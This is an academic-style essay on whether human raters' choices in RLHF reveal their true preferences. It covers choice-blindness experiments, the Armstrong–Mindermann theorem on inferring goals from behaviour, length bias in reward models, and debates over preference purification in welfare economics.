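Making a choice may change what a person prefers. Since the 1950s, psychologists have reported that people like an option more after choosing it and like the rejected one less. In a typical experiment, people rate some paintings, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them all again. The rating of the chosen painting tends to rise, and that of the rejected one tends to fall.

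Chen and Risen showed in 2010 that this pattern can appear even if choosing has no effect on preferences. They had people complete both rounds of ratings before making a choice, and found the same rise and fall. If ratings are an imprecise measure of a stable preference, the choice gives extra information about which painting the person liked more. The second rating will then tend to agree with the choice, whichever comes first.

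In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues avoided this problem by manipulating what people believed they had chosen. They showed 40 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. For three pairs per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, and the person explained why he or she had preferred it. Everyone later chose from the same pairs again. People repeated 93% of their original choices for ordinary pairs but only 57% for pairs in which the experimenter had switched the photographs.

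For switches that people never noticed, the figure was 44%. This lower number may partly reflect weak preferences, which could make people both less likely to notice a switch and more likely to change their minds. The fall from 93% to 57% doesn't have this problem, because it includes the switches that people noticed.

People also spent longer looking at a rejected face after a switch, which might have made it more appealing. In a second experiment, Johansson and colleagues had some people look at the rejected photograph for ten seconds without pretending they had chosen it. These people repeated 78% of their choices, compared with 62% after a switch. With 20 people in each group, the difference is only just statistically significant, so longer viewing may account for some of the change.

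Wu argues from this work that misleading people about their choices can go unnoticed and can also change their preferences. Wu's own participants didn't choose a second time, so the effect on preferences remains untested for AI answers.

Raters sometimes click the wrong button, and Johansson and colleagues suggest that a random slip like this could have a similar effect to a card trick, if people infer what they like from what they seem to have chosen. A rater who meant to pick the cautious answer about a cough but picked the confident one might start to favour confident answers. This rater's later answers would then repeat the mistake instead of averaging it out. Slips in opposite directions by different raters could still cancel out, which is a reason to prefer new raters to more judgments from the same ones.

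### Training raters to fit the formula

If questions and training can change people's choices, a developer could use them to do so deliberately. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to bring people's choices closer to the assumptions of the algorithm that learns from them. Participants learned a simple driving game and then compared short stretches of driving. In the game, players lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the destination.

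The learning algorithm depends on an assumption about how people compare two stretches. They might add up the points within each one, or they might judge how good the driver's decisions were. Suppose a car starts seven moves from its destination. In one stretch, it makes three moves in the wrong direction and collects three coins, which leaves it ten moves away with 0 points. In the other, it makes three moves toward the destination, which leaves it four moves away with −3 points. The first stretch has more points, but driving straight to the destination afterward would bring the final score to 40, compared with 43 after the second stretch, so the decisions in the second stretch were better.

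The researchers tried to shift people toward each way of comparing. They displayed the relevant totals, taught people to calculate them, or changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| Change to the task | People in each group | Shift toward adding up points | Shift toward judging decisions |
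|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the totals | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching people to calculate them | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching them, then switching to a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Small | Not significant |

Most of the groups were tiny, and people compared routes in a game rather than answers from a chatbot. Still, displaying and teaching had clear effects within the original game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that judging decisions didn't carry over to the new game because the calculations tired people. People also tended to judge decisions without prompting, which left less room for improvement.

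The researchers say their method changes how people express a preference without changing the preference itself. That is plausible in the game, because everyone had learned the same point values beforehand. Chatbot raters have no point values for honesty and tact. If a company trains them to put immediate usefulness first, the training may help some raters express a view they already hold and give others a new one. Both groups could then rate with the same consistency.

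Even in the game, the algorithm did not always learn better when people's choices fitted its assumptions more closely. In most of the experiments, it learned to play well more often from the choices of people whom the researchers had influenced. But after people learned to add up points, an algorithm that assumed they chose this way did worse than it did with untrained people's choices, even though the trained people's choices fitted the assumption better. The researchers attribute this to a problem of identifiability, meaning that more than one set of point values may explain such choices, even if people follow the rule faithfully.

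## Why choices alone do not reveal the goal behind them

The fourth premise of the argument is that choices alone do not show how much they reflect a rater's values and how much they reflect mistakes. This is a broader version of the problem in the driving game. If the premise is right, the problem would remain even if raters always answered consistently, ignored the screen layout and answered as many questions as a developer wanted.

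### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work with Atari clips, describes an "easy goal inference problem" in which a developer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what one rater would do in every possible situation. The table also includes the reasons the rater would give. The task is to use it to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. The problem is "easy" only in that it removes every practical obstacle, and Christiano considered it wide open.

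The table already predicts the rater perfectly, so better prediction wouldn't help. A chatbot that followed the table would copy the rater's mistakes. If the rater believes whichever date for a treaty sounds more authoritative, the chatbot would give that date. Copying may be enough when the aim is to match a human expert. To do better than the rater, the chatbot has to identify which entries in the table are mistakes and follow only the rest.

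The inferred goal therefore depends mostly on the model of the rater's mistakes. Predictive accuracy, the usual test of a model, can't show whether this part is right. One developer might count the rater's taste for authoritative prose as a mistake while another counts it as something the rater values, and both of their models can predict every entry in the table.

Christiano observed that existing models of human mistakes were very simple, often just random error with a tendency toward better actions. A realistic model of mistakes would probably be as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour. Asking what the brain is optimizing doesn't help, because the answer is most likely something like reproductive success.

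### Any behaviour fits any goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. They split a person into two parts. The reward, R, gives a number to each action the person could take in each situation. The planner, p, turns a reward into behaviour, and contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. If π is the complete table of behaviour, an explanation of it is any pair (p, R) for which

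p(R) = π.

The developer knows the behaviour π and wants to find the reward R behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. Their one-line proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. Without assumptions about the planner, the developer cannot rule out any reward from behaviour alone.

Take a rater who always picks the longer of two answers. At least four explanations fit:

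| Explanation | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Values length | Higher for longer answers | Pick the answer with the higher reward |
| Values accuracy and mistakes length for it | Higher for accurate answers | Pick the answer that seems more accurate, judging by length |
| Values nothing here and follows a habit | Zero for every answer | Pick the longer answer whatever the reward |
| Wants brevity and chooses badly | Higher for shorter answers | Pick the answer with the lower reward |

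All four predict the same choice for every pair of answers, but they call for different chatbots. The first rater would want long answers, the second accurate ones and the fourth short ones, while the third wouldn't care.

Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. For example, adding ten to every reward changes nothing. Other ambiguity disappears when an observer sees the same person in different settings. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a proof that two settings can be enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. But the proof relies on a known rule for how the person turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that when this rule is also unknown, no number of settings is guaranteed to help.

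An AI system's regret is how far it falls short of the best it could have done for the person. Whatever the system does, its regret would be at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists face a similar problem, because infinitely many theories fit any set of observations. They usually choose the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether the same preference would work for inferring goals from choices. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

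Anyone who has a pair (p, R) can calculate the behaviour π by applying the planner to the reward. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for π itself. Three explanations come very close to this minimum, because a programmer can build them from π with hardly any extra code:

- a reward of zero for everything, with a planner that always produces π
- a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that picks the highest reward
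- the negative of that reward, with a planner that picks the lowest

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. For the rater, they amount to following a habit, valuing length, and wanting brevity but choosing badly. Many people would find it most natural to say that the rater mistakes length for accuracy, but that explanation is probably longer because it has to specify what accuracy is and when the rater confuses length with it. In a common version of the preference for simplicity, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so 20 extra bits would make it about a million times less likely.

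Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step without proving it. A full account of a person's biases would need a great deal of detail, such as exactly how far an irrelevant number shifts the price that this person would pay for wine, and how far for chocolate. But suppose the natural explanation turned out to be short after all. It would still have a rival of almost the same length. For any planner p, define a reversed planner by −p(R) = p(−R). Then

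(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer a goal to its exact opposite. Suppose a rater always picks the answer that seems most accurate. The rater may want accurate answers and be good at choosing them, or may want inaccurate answers and be so bad at choosing them that they always pick the one that seems most accurate. The second explanation reverses both the reward and the planner, which turns the reward into choices. This leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only two minus signs to the program that describes the rater.

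The result has limits because the length of a program depends on the computer language. Someone could invent a language in which the natural explanation is a single symbol and every other explanation is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like finding a maximum or adding a minus sign are short, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. The exception for contrived languages is little help to a developer, who would already have to know the right explanation to invent a language that favors it.

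The theorem describes people who always do the same thing in the same situation, but real raters vary. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their set-up can imitate random behaviour, and Rawat and Rust describe a similar result for choices with random variation. If each action's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, the usual formula reproduces the person's behaviour exactly. For a rater who picks the longer answer 80% of the time, the rewards are −0.22 for the longer answer and −1.61 for the shorter one. The formula converts this gap of 1.39 back into 80%, whether the rater likes length or is misled by it.

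A standard reward model allows only for random error, so it has to treat any consistent mistake as a preference. Rohin Shah, who has tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour, makes this point in an interview with Daniel Filan. The model's only other explanation would be that chance produced the same mistake every time.

### Telling the four raters apart

Most people would expect to identify the right explanation by watching the rater a little longer or asking a few questions. They may well succeed, but each test relies on an assumption:

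| Further observation | What it suggests | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The rater switches to the shorter answer after seeing proof that the longer one is wrong | Values accuracy | The proof corrected a belief, and the rater isn't just deferring to the company |
| The rater stops favouring longer answers when given more time | Was following a habit | Careful choices express values better than quick ones |
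| The rater says that short answers are better | Wants brevity | People know and honestly report what they value |
| The rater still picks the longer answer after learning that both are equally accurate | Values length | No other mistake remains, such as taking length for effort |

These assumptions are reasonable, though not always true. In Wu's experiment, for example, people sometimes gave specific reasons for preferring an answer they had just rejected. The theorem also still applies, because the complete table of behaviour would already contain the results of all four tests. A rater who loves long answers but always defers to an employer's corrections would also switch after seeing the proof. A developer would be right to reject that explanation as contrived, but would be relying on a view of what people are generally like.

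Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which goals people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and nobody can derive them from behaviour alone. They compare this to David Hume's argument that facts never establish what ought to be the case without a further premise.

Deciding what counts as an action can also involve a normative assumption. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. An algorithm will infer something about the pilot's values if it records the blow as a choice, but not if it treats the blow as a reflex.

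Most rating data would not support even the tests in the table, because datasets do not reliably identify the rater, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note.

### The longer answer in practice

Answer length has a large influence on RLHF, so developers have had to decide what to do about it. In a 2024 study by Singhal and colleagues, described in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF brings. One explanation, from *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), is that annotators unconsciously associate longer answers with better ones. But *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which presents a method for removing the effect, concedes that people may partly want length. Thorough explanations take more words, and users sometimes ask for them.

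Adding length to the reward-model formula shows why ratings can't settle the matter. Suppose answer A is d hundred characters longer than answer B. Let v be how much the rater values each extra hundred characters, and m how much each extra hundred misleads the rater into overrating an answer. If q stands for every other quality of an answer, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(q_A − q_B + (v + m)d).

The ratings reveal only the sum v + m. Kirk and colleagues found a 57% rise in odds for each extra 100 characters, which would make the sum about 0.45 if longer replies were no better in other ways. A developer who treats the whole sum as value will score a reply 1.35 higher than an otherwise equal reply that is 300 characters shorter, while a developer who treats it as mistake will score the two the same. Both models of the rater fit the ratings equally well, and more ratings would only measure the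 sum more precisely.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that two methods of reducing the influence of answer length also made reward models less accurate, and more than doubled their failures on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. The methods may have removed something people wanted. But accuracy here means agreement with annotators, so the results are evidence of harm only if the annotators weren't making a mistake on those prompts.

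*BA-DPO* (2026) handles this more openly by having the designer declare which attribute is the bias. The method then corrects for that attribute when training on the preferences. A different approach, in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), gives less weight to comparisons that are likely to reflect a bias. It does this through a number β in the formula

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B)).

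When β is low, the choice is weak evidence of which answer is better. Standard training uses the same β for every comparison, while this method lets β vary with context. A person or program still has to judge which comparisons are less reliable.

### How far shared assumptions can go

Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgments often agree. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone walks to a café that has already closed. Nearly everyone would infer that the person wanted a drink and didn't know the opening hours, but an algorithm that assumed the person knew everything might conclude that they wanted a walk. The agreement among people suggests that they share many normative assumptions, which developers could try to identify and build into algorithms.

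This seems the best reply to the theorem, and it works well for clear factual errors. People agree less on harder cases. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices in the Allais paradox were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Raters who compare the two answers about the friend's business plan might similarly disagree about whether choosing the gentle one shows kindness or a lack of courage.

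A simple model of mistakes can also be good enough when the task is narrow, such as Christiano's example of driving from one place to another, as opposed to designing a city or running a company. Rawat and Rust report that researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. They report that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Travellers know roughly what they want from a route, and their lapses are probably close enough to random. Many ratings of AI answers are similar, including those where one answer contains an obvious error.

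If a person's goal is known, their behaviour can reveal their mistakes. Rawat and Rust cite a study that assumed professional tennis players wanted to win, and so could infer what they believed about where to serve. When neither goals nor beliefs are known, the two are hard to separate. A rater who picks the confident answer about the cough might see a 2% chance of a missed illness with a loss of 50 points, or a 10% chance of one with a loss of 10 points. The expected loss is one point either way. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) found this pattern in a statistical model of choices under uncertainty, where the data could determine expected utilities precisely while giving little information about the beliefs and utilities behind them.

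In a 2019 study, which Shah describes in the interview with Filan, Shah and colleagues used tasks with known goals to learn biases. They trained a neural network to act as the planner while also learning the reward, using simulated people with known biases in small grid worlds. When they fitted both to the behaviour without further assumptions, the learned rewards were useless, and pursuing them earned about zero on average. They then tried two extra assumptions. The first was that the rewards for some tasks were known, so they learned the planner from those tasks and used it to infer the rewards for the rest. The second was that people were close to optimal, so they started with a planner that made the best choices and let it change to fit the behaviour.

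A company could try the first version on its raters by collecting their choices on factual questions with known answers, measuring how much length misled them, and subtracting that amount from their ratings of other answers. In the formula above, this would give an estimate of m. The correction would work only if length misleads raters as much when they judge tact as when they judge dates. Shah says it is hard even to define "the same" planner across tasks, since one planner can contain a different rule for each task.

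*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that the values behind a choice can be recovered from the choice itself. It fits a wider range of motives to choices in games about how people treat each other. The results are good evidence that richer models can distinguish motives that simpler ones merge. But the method still needs a model of how motives lead to choices, and that model relies on normative assumptions.

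### When the model of mistakes is slightly wrong

Any model of human mistakes will be imperfect, so it matters how much damage a small error does. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does 99 days of boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring work will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the correct goal but a few small errors elsewhere could easily predict less well, in which case a developer choosing by accuracy would pick the wrong model.

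In one simulation, an observer watched Alice, who had nine days to finish a tedious task and put it off until the last day. One model assumed that Alice chose rationally apart from random error. After six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A second model allowed that Alice might give too much weight to avoiding immediate effort, and it never assigned a high probability to that conclusion.

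*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how much a wrong model of a person can distort the reward inferred from their behavior. Its pessimistic result concerns tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering. For any set of observations, the paper constructs a hypothetical person who differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one, at a squared distance of more than half the maximum possible. The construction is contrived, because this person departs from the model at exactly the actions that the observer recorded. The result also doesn't apply directly to a choice between two answers, because the options aren't continuous.

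Their optimistic result puts a limit on the average error:

average of (inferred reward − true reward)² ≤ (2/c) × D.

Here D measures how far the person's real choice probabilities are from those the model would give for the same true reward. The constant c is larger when the way choices respond to the reward makes the reward easier to infer. Halving D halves the upper limit on the error. The result requires a regularity condition on behaviour, which roughly means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found simple cases that break this condition, but in their tests small errors in the model led to only small errors in the inferred reward. The tests covered grid worlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, and included a bias derived from real players.

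This is a good reason to keep improving models of human behaviour, but developers may not be able to tell when they have succeeded, because calculating D requires the true reward, which they are trying to find. In the length example, a developer who treats the rater's mistake as a value can predict every choice and still have a poor model of the rater.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers the worst case over all possible rewards and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Inference that assumes people act optimally can fail if the model is wrong in any way, while inference that allows for random mistakes can withstand some kinds of model error. But under any of the standard models, even a tiny error about how much people discount the future, or about how actions lead to consequences, can make the inferred reward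 almost unrelated to the true one.

The two studies are compatible, since one bounds the average error under favourable conditions and the other covers every reward possible in principle. Skalse and Abate's result probably matters less for comparisons of finished answers, which involve little planning, than for systems that infer a user's goals from months of activity.

### What an observer can learn by intervening

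Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, asked whether an observer could at least tell that a person was biased. In their model, a user chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown odds, and the observer sees which machine the user plays but not the results. Suppose a machine pays out half the time, and the user notices every win but mistakes 40% of losses for wins. To the user, the machine will seem to pay out 1 × 50% + 0.4 × 50% = 70% of the time. The user will then behave exactly like an unbiased user whose machine really pays out 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method can tell the two users apart by their choices, however long the observer watches.

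Intervening can help an observer identify some biases. For example, people may be more likely to misread losses on a machine they already trust. To test for this bias, the observer can force a trusted machine to lose repeatedly. An unbiased user soon leaves, while a biased one keeps playing. In simulations, 16 forced losses in a row separated the two almost completely. But the test can't distinguish an unbiased user from one who overlooks some wins and always recognizes losses, because both see forced losses correctly. The test is also guaranteed to work only if the person has one of the biases in the model. Real choices might instead reflect habit, strategy or changing goals.

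Biechy and colleagues say that so many forced failures would be too disruptive for real users, and that developers should never fabricate outcomes. In their model, an observer who could see the payouts could tell the users apart without intervening. Similarly, a company can check some of the answers itself and see whether its raters approve of wrong ones. This is less disruptive than forcing failures, but it works only where the company has a way to check.

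People who are still learning what they like pose a related problem. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. An observer that assumes only that the person's choices improve enough over time can learn which option is best for them, but no method is guaranteed to recover how they would rank the rest. The observer can recover the full set of values if it makes a stronger assumption about how the person's errors depend on their changing estimates. A reward model needs something closer to the full set, because it has to score mediocre answers as well as the best one.

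When several goals still fit a rater's feedback, an AI system could act cautiously by choosing whatever does best in the worst case among them, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For a rater who may value either length or accuracy, this might favour answers that are accurate and fairly detailed. But if the opposite of each goal also fits, any answer that does well under one goal does badly under its opposite, so caution gives no useful guidance. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests narrowing the possible goals with prior knowledge of what "human-like" goals look like. That would rule out a rater who wants inaccurate answers, but probably not one who simply likes long ones.

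## What could count as the true goal

Developers who try to narrow down a rater's possible goals assume that one of those goals is the true one. Critics of relying on repeated feedback make the same assumption when they conclude that feedback alone can't recover the true goal. Whether a true goal exists depends on what developers want the ratings for, which they seldom state.

### Three roles for raters

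*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for raters. One is extension, in which raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. A rater should pick the answer the designers would pick, and the designers can overrule any rating they disagree with. OpenAI's researchers saw InstructGPT this way. They wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they tended to reject raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

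Raters can also provide evidence about something that doesn't depend on the designers. If it is a fact such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, a company needs raters with the relevant knowledge. If it is a fact about other people, such as whether a community finds a word offensive, the simplest approach is to recruit a representative sample of that community.

In Coyne's remaining role, raters have authority of their own, so their ratings count because of who gave them, as votes do. Coyne compares such raters to a small legislature, which can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. A lone contractor doesn't have this authority. To have it, a group would need to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the company would probably have to accept the group's authority.

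A preference that a rater constructs while answering means something different in each role. If the rater acts as an extension of the designers, it is a lapse, because the rater was supposed to apply the designers' view. But the designers may not have one. InstructGPT's researchers answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and they may have constructed some of those answers on the spot too. This matters less when raters act as an extension of the designers, because the designers then have the right to decide.

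If the rater is giving evidence of a fact, a constructed preference (one formed while answering) is measurement error. A dose, for example, is safe or unsafe however someone words the question. But if the rater is giving evidence of a community's view, and most members would also form their opinions while answering, the share who call a word offensive may change with the wording of the survey, and no single figure would be the community's view.

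Under the authority role, a constructed preference may be a legitimate decision. Legislators often make up their minds during a debate, and their votes still count. But the procedure has to leave the decision to the raters. Coyne argues that a company undermines raters' authority if it selects them for agreeing with the designers and overrules them when they disagree. A similar objection applies if the screen layout determines how raters vote, since its designer then holds much of the power.

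Raters often can't tell whose standards they should apply. OpenAI told its raters to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which they could judge by company policy, their own views or the community's standards. Coyne suggests that unclear instructions may partly explain why raters agree so little. Two raters with settled views may disagree because they are answering different questions.

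### What a rater would prefer after reflection

The true goal could instead be what a rater would prefer after learning the relevant facts and thinking the matter through. A constructed preference would then do little harm if reflection would correct it. But this goal becomes unclear if the same person could reflect carefully and reach different conclusions.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman defended something like this target in 2015 emails, which Sugden (2024) published in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*. Kahneman accepted that choices change with context, but thought people often have a sense of which choices reflect their "true self". Most would say they express their true self better when they are calm and have time to think.

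In one of Kahneman's examples, people imagine arriving at a theatre and finding that they have lost either their ticket or its price in cash, and say whether they would buy a new ticket. Kahneman had informally asked people both questions in a row. Those asked first about the lost ticket often said they wouldn't buy another, then said they would if they had lost cash. Those asked first about the lost cash said they would buy a ticket in both cases. The first answer carried over only when the cash question came first, which Kahneman took as a sign that people trust their answer to that question more.

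By contrast, Kahneman reported, again from informal observation, that people were "dumbfounded" when they saw they had contradicted themselves in response to two descriptions of a disease that threatens 600 people. Neither description seemed to reveal their real preference better than the other. Kahneman concluded that the true self has no answer to some questions.

The statistician Leonard Savage resolved a similar contradiction in his own preferences, though perhaps not in the only possible way. In a version of the Allais paradox, he preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Expected utility theory rules out this combination of preferences.

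Savage then redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets. In both choices, only 11 of the tickets affected which option was better. With those tickets, both choices were between a sure $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million. Savage preferred the sure $500,000, so he reversed his second preference and felt that he had corrected an error.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that Savage introduced a third question and let his answer overrule one of his earlier ones. Expected utility theory didn't require him to trust that answer most. Someone else could have kept the preference for the 10% chance of $2.5 million and given up the certain $500,000. Reflection made Savage's preferences consistent, but that doesn't show he had discovered what he preferred all along.

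### One request and four targets

One of Coyne's examples is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election. Suppose one answer says that Joe Biden won, and another declines to take a position and links to the official results. A rater picks the first answer when the screen mentions accuracy and the second when it mentions political neutrality. The table has two rows for evidence, because evidence can be about a fact or about a community.

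| Target | What would settle the choice | What the rater's change of mind means |
|---|---|---|
| The designers' judgment | Company policy on political questions | The rater doesn't know the policy, or there isn't one |
| Evidence of a fact | The result shows that the plain answer is true, but not that a chatbot must give it | Not necessarily an error, since the rater may know who won |
| Evidence of a community's view | What people in the community want from a chatbot | The community's answer may also depend on the question |
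| The raters' authority | A fair vote by a representative group | The vote may stand, unless the screen decided it |
| Preference after reflection | What the rater would choose after seeing both screens and hearing the arguments | It depends on whether reflection would favour one answer |

Coyne recommends the authority role here. Who won the election is a matter of fact, but whether a chatbot should refuse to state the winner raises a question of democratic legitimacy. This is debatable, since a panel could vote to withhold a well-established fact because the subject is divisive. Coyne allows for limits on the panel's discretion, and a company could reasonably let a panel decide how a chatbot handles political arguments without letting it vote on whether to state election results.

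For questions of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, Coyne favours extension, because companies have a legitimate interest in how their products talk. A single set of ratings that covers accuracy, style and political balance therefore has no single true goal. Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings for each quality, with suitable raters and instructions. Someone, perhaps the designers or a representative panel, would still have to decide how much each quality counts.

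### Removing the mistakes from choices

Welfare economists have had a similar dispute. They usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which is difficult if those preferences change with context. Many behavioural economists treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and try to work out what each person would have chosen without them, an approach known as preference purification. In the version that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized, a person's true preference is what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

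Purification is least controversial when the mistake is obvious. Customers who overpay for identical electricity, for example, have probably misunderstood the tariffs. Infante and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and chose whether to sell it for the same sums. Both groups could go home with the same things, but the choosers valued the mug at a median of $3.12 and the sellers at $7.12. The difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from it which value is wrong.

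Infante and colleagues question whether a consistent preference lies behind such choices. In their example, a man called Joe picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is more prominent. They then imagine "SuperReasoner", who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, but this may not determine how much health should count against pleasure. If it doesn't, he can take whichever food is more prominent without making an error.

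Purification assumes that perfect reasoning would always produce a consistent preference. According to Infante and colleagues, this treats Joe as if he contained an "inner rational agent" with clear preferences that his psychology prevents him from acting on. They object that economists assume people have this capacity for consistent judgment without explaining how it works. They don't accuse economists of believing that such an agent literally exists.

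They accept a more modest practice, which they call regularization. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to a survey about treatments. The doctor could fit a consistent model to those answers to reach a decision, without claiming that the patient held the model's preferences all along. A reward model can be used the same way. It turns contradictory ratings into a usable ranking, but the consistency comes from its formula, which gives every answer a single score.

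### Defences of purification

In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) denies that purification needs an inner rational agent. Hausman's example is someone who cares about health and appearance but sometimes binges on sugar and deeply regrets it afterwards. These facts suggest that the person prefers fruit to cake, and learning them takes only ordinary knowledge of the person.

Infante and colleagues replied in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) by adding detail to the example. Joe values his health, but he also values small pleasures and thinks life has a place for spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he is in front of a mirror, but in the cafeteria he would have regretted not bringing enough money to buy it. Asking Joe which mood represents his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on his mood.

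The two versions of the example describe different people. If Joe regrets the cake whenever he thinks about it and never regrets the fruit, Hausman has good evidence that Joe prefers fruit. If Joe has regrets whichever he chooses, those regrets are no longer evidence that he prefers fruit. Raters could differ in the same way, and the same rater could have a settled view about medical advice but not about tact.

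In 2023 Lukas Beck defended purification using structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, whatever reasoning produced them. On this account, a person's purified preferences are the ones they would have if their attitudes were changed just enough to fit together. Suppose someone intends to stay healthy, believes this requires choosing fruit, and still intends to choose cake. Dropping either intention would remove the conflict. When two such changes are equally small, Beck would choose between them using general knowledge about welfare, such as the fact that good health usually benefits people.

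Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, accepts for the sake of argument that rationality requires consistent preferences. It still doesn't follow that an inconsistent person has one true set of them. Thoma illustrates this with someone who is comparing three flats:

| | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat X | Small | Medium | Short |
| Flat Y | Medium | Short | Long |
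| Flat Z | Large | Long | Medium |

Flat Y beats flat X on size and commute, Z beats Y on size and nature, and X beats Z on commute and nature. If this person always prefers the flat with more advantages, they prefer Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z, which forms a cycle. Rationality may require them to break the cycle, since an estate agent could charge a fee for every change of mind. But they could break it by reversing any of the three preferences, and may have no reason to choose one over the others.

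Thoma therefore objects to settling such cases by appeal to health. There may be good reasons to do so, but an economist who does is no longer measuring only what people want by their own standards. Similarly, a company could decide that its chatbot should favour caution whenever raters' preferences are unclear. That policy might be sensible, but the company couldn't claim to have learned it from the ratings.

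True preferences may also depend on context. *Permissible preference purification* (2024) argues that this doesn't rule out purification, but requires economists to find out why a choice changes with context before they correct it. For example, a rater who overlooked half of an answer on a crowded screen has made a mistake, but one who values tact more after reading about a bereavement may not have.

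In *The view from Manywhere* (2024), Lecouteux and Mitrouchev give weight to people's ability to confront their own conflicting judgments. They consider a situation better if it makes people aware of more contexts in which they could face a choice. By that standard, a company should show raters how their answers differ between two screens and let them respond. Some raters would probably settle on one answer, and others would find good reasons for both.

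### Whether there is a fact to recover

The experiments show that people's choices between the same options can change with context in a consistent direction. Concluding that people have no true preference in such cases requires three further premises:

- The context has no bearing on the merits of the options.
- A true preference has to come from the person's own attitudes, and not from an independent standard of what is good for people.
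- Nothing in those attitudes, including what the person would think after reflection, favours the choice made in one context over the choice made in another.

The first premise is usually easy to accept, as with the position of a cake on a counter. The second is philosophical, and not everyone accepts it. Hausman, for example, thinks preferences are often good evidence of what benefits people, but that well-being doesn't consist in satisfying them. On that view, there could be a fact about which option is better for Joe even if his preferences never settle.

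The third premise is partly empirical, but experiments on preference reversals rarely test it, because most record people's choices without following them through a long period of reflection. Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews came closer to testing it, but the experimenter was pressing the students to be consistent. Kahneman's observations suggest that the premise holds for some questions but not others.

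Defenders of purification must also assume that a person's true preferences stay the same across contexts even when the person's choices do not, which the experiments don't show. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022), in *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics*, call this assumption normative context-independence. They argue that it is hard to justify when choices depend on context, so a general method for inferring true preferences may be impossible.

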